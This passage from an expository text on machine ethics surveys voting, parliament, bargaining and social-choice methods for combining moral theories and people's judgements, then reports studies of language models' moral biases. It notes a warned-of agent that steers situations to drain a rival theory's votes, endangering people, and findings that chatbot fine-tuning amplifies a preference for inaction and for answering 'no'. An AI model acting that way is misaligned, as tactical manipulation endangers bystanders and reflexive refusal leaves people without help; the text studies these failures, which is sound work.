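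The tests took place in gridworlds, which are simple simulated maps made of squares. A runaway trolley was heading for X people on the main track, with X ranging from 1 to 10. A software agent could divert the trolley onto a side track with one or two people, push a large man into its path, or do nothing. Each test offered some of the options below.

| | Divert to 1 person | Divert to 2 people | Push the large man | Do nothing | "Doomsday" |
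|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −10 |

In the simplest test, the agent could only do nothing or divert the trolley to one person. Under Nash voting, it followed whichever theory had the higher credence, whether two people or ten were in danger. Saving votes had no benefit when there was only one decision, so each theory's voting program used its whole budget however little was at stake. When a run contained two trolleys and the programs had no information about how many people the second would threaten, they saved some votes if the first threatened only a few. The agent's choice then depended somewhat on the number of people in danger.

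In another test, the agent could compromise by diverting the trolley to two people. Utilitarianism favours pushing the man and deontology favours doing nothing, but diverting is fairly good on both theories when X is large. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose it, because a program with even a slight lead in credence could cast all its votes for its favourite option. The programs had been using exact information about each other to vote tactically. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained them without indicating which theory they were competing against, the agent occasionally compromised.

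Training often failed to settle on a stable result. Ecoffet and Lehman also warned, without testing it, that a program might learn to steer the machine into situations that are very bad by a rival theory's standard, so that the rival uses up its voting budget. The machine could then endanger people nearby to gain an advantage in a later vote.

### Dividing by the spread

Variance voting prevents tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its actual scores. It extends the rescaling that Bogosian proposed to machines that make a series of decisions. The total for an action a is

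V(a) = Σ C(T) × (Q_T(a) − μ_T) / σ_T,

and the machine takes the action with the highest total. Here Q_T(a) is the total choiceworthiness that theory T expects from now on if the machine does a, and μ_T is the average of Q_T over the available actions. The spread, σ_T, is found by taking the variance of those values in each situation the machine meets, averaging over the situations, and taking the square root. Subtracting μ_T and dividing by σ_T removes the effect of the units. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied deontology's penalty for diverting the trolley by ten, an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness changed its behaviour, but one that used variance voting did not.

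Because σ_T is an average over many situations, the agent can still respond to the stakes in a particular one. A rough calculation, not one of Ecoffet and Lehman's results, illustrates this. It assumes that each run is one choice between diverting the trolley to one person and doing nothing, with every value of X from 1 to 10 equally likely. Utilitarianism's spread is then about 2.6 and deontology's is 0.5. With two people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.84, but with ten people the threshold is about 0.37. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, variance voting responded to the number of people, and it chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close.

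In another test, a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Under utilitarianism the lie itself doesn't matter, while under deontology it is wrong, but much less wrong than pushing. With an ordinary learning method, the agent often lied and then did not push, which is worse than doing nothing by deontology's standard and no better by utilitarianism's. The method estimated the value of lying for utilitarianism as if that theory would also control the next step, but deontology then won the vote against pushing. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed this error by basing each theory's estimates on what the agent would actually do next, given all the votes.

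Variance voting has its own stability problem. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which each choice changes the situations the machine meets later, and so changes the spreads. Whichever first move the machine settles on, the new spreads favour the other, so training alternates between the two forever. They found no such cycle in their experiments, and suggested that a machine allowed to choose at random could avoid it.

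### An option nobody wants

In the last test, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a large number of people. Both theories rank this far below every other option, and the agent never chose it. Yet in many cases, having the option made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley.

The reversal is easy to reproduce by hand for a single situation. The illustrative figures below, which are not from the paper, assume ten people on the track, credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and spreads calculated from this situation alone.

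| | Divert | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without doomsday** | | | |
| Utilitarianism | 1 | −1 | |
| Deontology | −1 | 1 | |
| Weighted total | 0.2 | −0.2 | |
| **With doomsday** | | | |
| Utilitarianism | 0.74 | 0.67 | −1.41 |
| Deontology | 0.59 | 0.82 | −1.41 |
| Weighted total | 0.68 | 0.73 | −1.41 |

Without the doomsday option, diverting the trolley wins 0.2 to −0.2. With it, doing nothing wins about 0.73 to 0.68, so nine more people are hit. Utilitarianism's scores run from −1 to −10 without doomsday, and adding doomsday's −300 raises their spread from 4.5 to about 139. Scores are divided by this spread, so utilitarianism's preference for diverting shrinks from 2 units to about 0.06. Deontology's preference for doing nothing shrinks less, from 2 units to about 0.22. The trolley is now diverted only if the credence in utilitarianism is at least about 0.77, instead of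 just over 0.5.

The firefighter robot's choice changed in the same way when its list of options included waiting in the hallway. Real robots can nearly always do something terrible, such as the tablet robot driving into the woman's legs. Whether its software lists that as an option is a programming detail, but under variance voting it could change how the robot responds when she refuses a tablet.

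One fix is to remove any option that every theory ranks below some other option before calculating the spreads. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails once the machine gives any credence to a theory that favors doomsday, because the option then has to stay on the list. Such a theory could change the machine's choice between diverting and doing nothing even if it had far too little support to win a vote. The extra option did not affect Nash voting, but that method doesn't account for stakes and rarely produces compromises.

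These results are all from 2021 and come from toy environments. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, and where training didn't settle, they showed the result they judged most representative of the equilibrium. The instability might therefore disappear with better training, or get worse in a more realistic setting. The doomsday reversal is stronger evidence because it follows from the formula, so a more powerful machine using it would have the same fault.

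### A parliament of theories

Another approach represents each theory with delegates who negotiate before they vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes across issues or propose new options. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) gave the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. This person might live selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to secure the donation.

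In an ordinary vote, delegates with 51 of 100 seats would have no reason to bargain. The delegates therefore believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to win over its opponents. In fact, the parliament chooses the option with the most votes, which avoids the risk that a lottery would pick a bad one.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count vertebrates, 10 who count all animals including clams, and 20 who hold that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord think the most plausible outcome is the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

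Arguing for the linguine is at least as easy. The 40 human-welfare delegates and the 30 vertebrate-welfare delegates prefer it to the curry, the 20 who oppose pork don't object to either dish, and only 10 delegates object to the clams. With only one dinner to decide, those 10 have little to offer the others in exchange. Two careful people can therefore run the same debate and choose different meals. A programmer would have to specify much more before a machine could run it.

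Newberry and Ord also favour the parliament because it can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories. One act scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. Averaging gives 5 to each extreme act and 4 to the compromise, so it never selects the compromise. But a coin toss between the extremes has an expected score of 5 on both theories. If the delegates care about expected scores, they should all prefer the toss to the compromise. People who still favour the compromise may be objecting to risk, or may not accept that the scores capture everything that matters.

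### Who gets the seats

Splitting a theory into several versions gives it no extra power because, as Newberry and Ord point out, delegates vote as individuals. Ten versions of utilitarianism with 9 delegates each have 90 votes in total, the same as one version with 90 delegates.

Under some voting rules, a theory gains votes when it is split into several versions. Ecoffet and Lehman describe one in which each theory's budget equals its credence and the number of votes it can cast is the square root of what it spends. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism gets about 0.77 votes and deontology 0.63. If deontology is split into two versions with credences of 0.2 each, they get about 0.89 votes together and win, even though both still recommend the same choice in the trolley problem. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its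 credence.

Splitting a theory into versions can also matter earlier, when designers set the credences. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight. If they had listed two versions of deontology and kept all the weights equal, deontology's total weight would have risen from one third to one half.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities released a working moral parliament in 2024 for dividing money between charitable projects. To represent the effective altruism movement, whose members aim to do the most good with their resources, its developers gave about two thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism, roughly in line with a 2019 survey of members. They ran the same parliament on nine projects under several decision rules. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI risk, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare alone.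 Approval voting and bargaining spread the money across many causes. The result depended mostly on the choice of decision rule, which a survey of moral views cannot settle.

The developers also reported that deontology did not fit the tool well, because deontologists may care more about which acts are permissible than about how much value each act has. A theory can therefore have its full share of seats and still be poorly represented.

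### One bargain or many

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) makes the negotiation precise using Nash's theory of bargaining, with moral theories in place of people. Each theory's gain from an act is its score for the act minus its score for the disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. The rule raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results and picks the act with the highest product.

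In one of their examples, Jenny has to make two separate choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters more, and a common-sense theory, under which the killing matters more. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

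| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Each theory gets its preferred option on the choice where it has more at stake. If they bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to trade, and under the rule she tosses a coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, so her expected score on each theory is 0 instead of 9.

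A machine with limited computing power can't always bundle its choices to avoid this loss. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a million ways, and a machine doesn't know most of its future decisions in advance. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament covering a lifetime of choices would be intractable, and recommend using common sense to decide what to put before it. Averaging avoids the problem when the moral issues are independent, because it gives the same answer whether the machine considers them together or one by one.

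The disagreement point can also give a minority theory control. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a theory with a credence of 0.9 scores two acts at 10 and 5, while a theory with a credence of 0.1 scores them at 1 and 10. If failing to agree scores 0 on both theories, the products are about 7.9 and 5.4, and the first act wins, as the majority theory recommends. If failing to agree instead scores −90 on the majority theory, the products are about 63 and 76, and the second act wins because the majority theory scores failing to agree so far below either act.

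In a parliament of people, a party could exploit the others' fear of failed talks by threatening to walk out. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so a designer has to choose what would happen if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options, including doing nothing and the worst available outcome by each theory's standards. They find bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, but tentatively conclude that at least one version of averaging is better overall.

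### Simulating the delegates

Language models can now write out a whole negotiation in seconds. In 2025, Levine and colleagues prompted a model to list everyone involved in a situation, think of possible solutions, and simulate how the parties would negotiate if they were rational and sought mutual benefit. The prompt also told the model to treat the result as the moral answer and ignore any other ideas about morality it had learned. The parties are the people affected, but a designer could replace them with delegates for moral theories.

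Such a parliament would have new weaknesses. If a single model writes every delegate's speeches, its bias towards one theory could affect which delegates give way, and the transcript might still read like a fair debate. The pretence of a lottery would also be hard to maintain, since a model that has read about the moral parliament may know that the option with the most votes always wins. The planner Kolker and colleagues described in 2025 avoids simulated debate by using hypothetical retrospection when theories are ranked equally.

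Even a short debate may take too long for a robot in a burning hallway, so its designers might have to run the debate beforehand and store the outcome as a rule.

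## Replacing moral theories with people's pooled judgements

Designers who combine moral theories by weighting or voting still have to choose which theories to include. They could instead ask many people what the machine should do, combine their moral judgements or preferences into one verdict, and program the machine to follow it. This way of combining people's views is called social aggregation.

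In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for pooling people's judgements. They argue that a system that draws on a broad group will be fairer, that a varied group is less likely to overlook something important, and that people will more readily accept a system they had a say in. They want designers to draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions and includes Arrow's theorem.

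The argument that pooling judgements improves accuracy works best for facts. If a hundred nurses each estimate how often a tablet causes dizziness, many of their errors will cancel out. For moral questions, Seth Baum points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that anyone who claims crowds give better answers needs a standard of "better". Using the crowd's own verdict as the standard makes the argument circular, while taking the standard from a moral theory means the designers have chosen a theory after all. The argument from fairness avoids this problem, because people can deserve a say in decisions that affect them even if they sometimes choose badly. Baum also mentions a less admirable motive for pooling judgements, that designers may prefer not to think about ethics themselves.

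### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to collect such judgements through a website about self-driving cars. Each session showed a visitor 13 accidents in which a car would kill someone whether it swerved or stayed on course, and asked which outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors: the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

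Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. They had weaker preferences for sparing athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a largely Latin American group.

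The public's answers clashed with the official guidelines of a German government commission, which in 2017 had proposed banning any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow the public, but they warned that there would be a strong backlash when a car that gave children no priority eventually killed one.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the survey into a program that could make the choice. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors. For each visitor, the program estimated weights for 23 features of an outcome, such as how many pregnant women or dogs it would kill. It then averaged the weights over all the visitors. A car about to crash would not have time to run 1.3 million separate models, so it would use these precomputed averages to score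 each outcome and pick the one with the highest score.

The program chose the same winner as a slower vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. These figures measure how much the averaging distorts the vote, not whether the choices were right. Noothigattu and colleagues say they had no way to check whether the real visitors would have agreed with the program's choices.

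Averaging the scores can mislead. Suppose swerving scores 1 point higher than staying on course for 60 of 100 visitors and 2 points lower for the other 40. The average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the car stays on course, although a vote among the individual models would favor swerving by about 51 to 49. In this kind of model, visitors who answer more consistently get larger score differences, so someone with one rigid rule can pull the average further than someone who weighs each case. The test results suggest that the average and the vote rarely disagreed.

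The quality of the answers is a more serious problem. The visitors were self-selected and gave only about 14 answers each on average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expected much of this noise to cancel out. Pooling the answers does cancel random mistakes, but it preserves any prejudice that most visitors share. Some answers may have been hunches that visitors would withdraw if asked to defend them. The scenarios also left out probabilities and degrees of injury, which matter in most real driving decisions.

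According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the survey's original purpose was purely descriptive. Using it to control cars requires a further argument that cars should do what the respondents prefer. The designers also shaped the answers by choosing the questions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving out race and ethnicity was itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values were neither an accurate picture of the culture nor based on an ethical principle.

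Some of the same researchers later helped a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. They asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees to make comparisons, and many made up to 100. The resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This is a better approach for the tablet robot, because the people who answered knew the work and had to live with the results.

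### Who counts and how to ask them

Seth Baum argues that society has no single collective view for a machine to discover, because the result depends on whose views designers choose to count, how they measure those views and how they combine them.

He illustrates the first decision with a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. Passengers benefit from speed, but almost everyone else benefits from slower driving, which uses less energy, so asking only the passengers favours speed. The choice is harder when some people affected cannot answer. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations can take part only if someone speaks for them. The designers of the tablet robot would have to decide whether to ask only patients or also their nurses and families, and who should speak for a patient with dementia.

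People's judgements are difficult to measure because different methods produce different answers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her views on how people ought to drive will save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm ten years away counts almost twice as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

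Designers could try to work out what people would want after careful reflection, which might filter out hasty answers. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Designers would also have to decide how long people should reflect, and whether alone or in a group.

The third decision is how to combine the views. Absolute prohibitions cause the same problem here as when a machine averages theories. One person may believe that heavy pollution is wrong whatever the benefits, while another believes the same of restrictions on how people drive.

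Designers can't leave these decisions to the machine or to the voters, because someone has to set the rules for the first vote. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The example also shows that people can use a flawed procedure to correct it. A hospital could publish its list of voters, let patients challenge it, and change it later. Baum does not conclude that designers should always impose their own theory, since they would still have to decide whether to count future people or animals.

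People can also exploit the rule for combining views. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two of them give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. An honest rating of 3 would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what the third person wants. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the false report gains nothing. Using the median doesn't stop people from influencing the opinions that others report, however. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values in order to bias the machines that follow them.

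### The Napalm Girl photograph

Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* by examining where moral choices arise inside the machine. They divide moral decision-making into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the features that matter and judges how good or bad each option is. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In the moral decision, it picks a permissible option and carries it out.

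Their example is a program that moderates posts on a social media platform. A user has posted an article about the dangers of chemical weapons with the photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked, injured child during the Vietnam War. The program can remove or keep the post, and it rates each option as good (+), bad (−) or neutral (0) on three features.

| | Naked child | Public domain | Historical importance |
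|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | + | 0 | − |
| Keep | − | + | + |

If the program counts the plus signs, keeping the post wins by two to one. Suppose it instead judges each option by its most decisive feature, and that this is historical importance for removing the post and the child's nakedness for keeping it. Both options then rate as bad, so neither wins.

The assessment stage can change the result again, even though the photograph and ratings stay the same. A rule that requires at least two good features permits only keeping the post. A rule that rejects any option with a bad feature permits neither option, so the program needs a fallback, such as choosing the less objectionable option or asking a person.

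Value aggregation combines the features of an option. Uncertainty aggregation is for when the program is unsure who will see the post or which moral view is correct. It combines the program's evaluations across those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, much as expected choiceworthiness does for theories. Social aggregation combines people's judgements, and many designers hope it will make the other two unnecessary.

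Suppose the platform asks its users, and 70% vote to keep the photograph. The program must then moderate another photograph of a naked child, which is in the public domain but has no historical importance. The vote does not show whether people were defending history or free access to public images. A learning algorithm will still extend the verdict to the new case, giving weight to features that nobody voted on. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik conclude that pooling judgements only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. The example supports them, although a platform could reduce the problem by asking voters for their reasons.

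Even conditions that seem like common sense can favour some moral views over others. Baum and Slavkovik propose that adding a good feature to an option should always raise its overall value. The rule that uses only the most decisive feature breaks this condition, because further good features don't change the result. Someone who thinks that no historical value can make up for displaying a naked child would reject the condition, so a program that enforced it would exclude that person's view before any vote.

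The economist Amartya Sen argued that some matters belong to individuals and not to the group. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, a survey of other users gives no reason to overrule them. Many people would say the same about the woman's refusal to take her tablet. If the decision is hers, the robot should not put it to a vote, however representative the voters are. Sen proved that no procedure can always respect such rights and also meet certain other conditions that people want.

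### Majorities that contradict each other

Pooling judgements can fail even when every voter is careful and consistent. Suppose three judges agree that a patient's refusal is binding only if the patient is competent and informed, but disagree about whether a particular patient meets those conditions.

| | Competent? | Informed? | Refusal binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
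| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Conitzer and colleagues cite 2002 work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on such inconsistent collective judgements. The tablet robot accepts the woman's refusal if it pools the answers about the two conditions, but may override her if it pools the final verdicts. If it stores all three majority answers as facts, they contradict each other, and the robot risks reaching absurd conclusions, as it does with conflicting duties.

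Adding conditions can widen the gap. Suppose a refusal must meet five conditions to be binding, and each of five judges thinks that a different one fails. For each condition, four of the five judges think it is met, but all five agree that the refusal is not binding.

A designer has to choose which answers to pool. Pooling the conditions gives the robot reasons it can state to the patient, but in the five-judge case the robot reaches a conclusion that no judge accepts. Pooling the verdicts follows what the judges wanted to happen but leaves the robot without a consistent explanation. The designer could instead require more than two thirds of the judges to agree before the robot adopts any answer. With two conditions, this rule always prevents the contradiction, but the robot would adopt no answer from the three judges in the table.

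The voting rule can matter even when people simply rank the options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be the tablet robot's options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accept | Remind | Message |
| 4 | Accept | Message | Remind |
| 9 | Remind | Message | Accept |
| 4 | Message | Accept | Remind |
| 2 | Message | Remind | Accept |

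Under instant runoff, the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its voters' ballots go to their next choices. Messaging the nurse drops out, and accepting the refusal then beats reminding her by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, and reminding her wins once the narrowest majority is dropped. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second, so messaging wins with 25 points, against 24 for reminding and 20 for accepting. Each option wins under one of the three rules, so the result depends on which rule is used.

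### How training can hide disagreement

Many developers of language models pool people's judgements without stating a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. A reward model learns to give each response a score that fits these comparisons, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

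Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often, on average, raters prefer a response to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and an equal chance of comparing any two responses, so real training will follow the rule only approximately. With the 23 voters above, a model trained this way would score messaging the nurse highest, although 13 of them would rather have the robot remind the woman again.

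The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which are common among a chatbot's possible responses. Suppose the robot can choose between two wordings of the reminder, and every voter ranks the two wordings next to each other. With four options, a first choice earns three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. Messaging the nurse now gets 35 points, but the more popular wording gets at least 36 and wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about what the robot should do. In language model training, people often compare responses generated by the model itself, so the phrasings it tends to produce could affect which response wins.

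The scores also don't show who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but some others may never learn how they could afford college.

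Suppose that 80% of the students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving them out. If these are the only two responses, the standard formula turns that 80% into a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of leaving the grants out. The reward model would learn the same difference if all the students had the same slight preference and each chose inconsistently, leaving the grants out 80% of the time.

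More comparisons of this kind would not solve the problem, because the students say which response they prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always use such comparisons to recover the ranking of responses by average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, for much the same reason that fanaticism is dangerous when a machine averages theories.

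Their partial remedy is to have the reward model learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The share fell to 53% when the researchers combined the two sets without labels, which revealed a conflict that a single score would have concealed.

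In this test, the researchers knew about the conflict in advance, and it came from different instructions rather than different moral views. Careless raters can also produce a wide range of scores. The method can alert a developer to a disputed response, but someone still has to find out why people disagree and decide what the chatbot should say.

### Representing several views

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys attempts to make this pooling explicit. It presents alignment partly as finding fair principles for including people's different values. It covers research that includes proofs that, under certain conditions, some training methods lack properties people would want in a voting rule. Developers can use such proofs to identify a failure before they train anything.

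Conitzer and colleagues had already sketched several explicit designs. In one, a jury ranks the same set of responses. The developers openly choose a voting rule and use it to combine the rankings before training begins, but several people must judge every case. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with certain characteristics would rate a response. The developers then run it on an imaginary population that matches the real one and combine the predicted ratings. This could correct for the college chatbot having too few low-income users. However, the predictions may hide disagreement within each group by treating people with similar characteristics as if they thought alike.

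A chatbot could also show users the disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of responses that together represent what people want, and presenting them as typical answers. Developers could instead build separate systems for groups that disagree, though this might divide people further and bring the systems into conflict.

A chatbot asked about the tablet can present the case for accepting the refusal alongside the case for messaging the nurse. The robot in the woman's room has to either message the nurse or not, so it still needs a rule for choosing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik say people should be able to trace such a rule to its moral reasons, challenge it and get it changed.

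## Measured failures of language models in moral decisions

Researchers study how large language models make moral decisions by giving them hundreds or thousands of moral cases and looking for patterns in the answers. They use this method because nobody can directly read a model's credences in moral theories or its rule for combining people's views. Since 2025, they have found several patterns that the models' developers probably didn't want.

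### Where a model's moral dispositions come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, including sermons, court judgments, advice columns and arguments between strangers. It therefore picks up ways of talking about right and wrong before anyone tries to teach it any. It probably also picks up the outlook of the people who wrote most of the text. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other societies.

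Developers then train the model on people's pooled ratings of its responses. Many developers also write a document of principles. During training, other models can compare the model's responses with this document, and the training rewards the responses that fit it better.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose current version Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic summarises the central aim as a good, wise and virtuous agent that shows judgement in real decisions, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement. This resembles virtue ethics more than a list of rules. According to a passage that rickmossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, Claude should avoid a fixed ethical framework and try for "calibrated uncertainty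 across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethical positions are views about what morality is, such as whether moral claims can be true.) Rickmossart would have liked firmer guidance. The complaint has some force, because an agent with calibrated credences still needs a way to turn them into a decision, and the quoted passage does not supply one.

OpenAI puts more weight on who is giving the instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. OpenAI wants them to do this even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case, citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi,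 lists an earlier version's rules for questions on which opinions differ, which covered taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and expressing uncertainty.

Suppose each company's model ran the tablet robot, and the hospital had told it to message the nurse after two refusals. Under OpenAI's approach, the robot would normally follow the hospital's instruction. Anthropic also expects Claude to follow instructions and guidelines, but it relies more on Claude's own judgement about the woman's refusal. This would make Claude harder for the hospital to predict. Claude would be more likely to notice if the instruction did not fit tonight's case, but it would also have more opportunity to judge the case wrongly.

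### Verdicts that change with the wording

A language model may answer no when asked whether a person should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and also answer no when asked whether the person should stay on the call rather than help. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this example to explain the experiments in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025).

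They looked for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when that leads to the worse result, and yes–no bias, a preference for one of the two words. These are easy to confuse, but the questions about the call can distinguish them. A model that simply prefers inaction would say no to leaving and yes to staying, while a model that prefers the word "no" would say no to both.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative US sample of 285 people. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, again found that the models favored inaction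 and that their answers changed between the "yes" and "no" forms of a question, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third used everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In that study, 404 Media reports, the two forms of a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The models also looked more altruistic than people, but this too depended on the wording. When the altruistic choice required no action, such as staying in a hated job that helps many others, the models picked it 99.25% of the time on average, compared with about half the time when it required action. People picked it about half the time in both cases.

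In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong forms of both biases, but the version with no fine-tuning and the one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that chatbot training is the source, though the comparison covers only one family of models. Feedback could miss the problem because a rater usually compares responses to a single question, and so doesn't see that the model also said no to the opposite question.

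Much smaller changes can also alter a verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that responses were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld, because the way the options were presented had distorted them. The same problem could also affect projects like the *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which compared many models with people on self-driving car dilemmas. Before interpreting a model's preference for pedestrians over passengers as a moral one, researchers have to check that it persists when the labels and order of the options change.

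### Thinking before answering

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether reasoning helps. It tests models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and it is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should stop him. A model that consistently favors killing the deer will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that answers no to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and has it killed in the second.

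Lee and colleagues first had eight models answer with only yes or no. They then tried four prompts that made the models write something before their final answer. The table shows averages across the eight models.

| What the model did | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reasoned step by step, then answered | 14% | 14% | 72% |
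| Stated a moral principle, then applied it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Gave a tentative answer, argued the opposite, then answered | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Gave a tentative answer, imagined the situation reversed, then answered | 57% | 1% | 42% |

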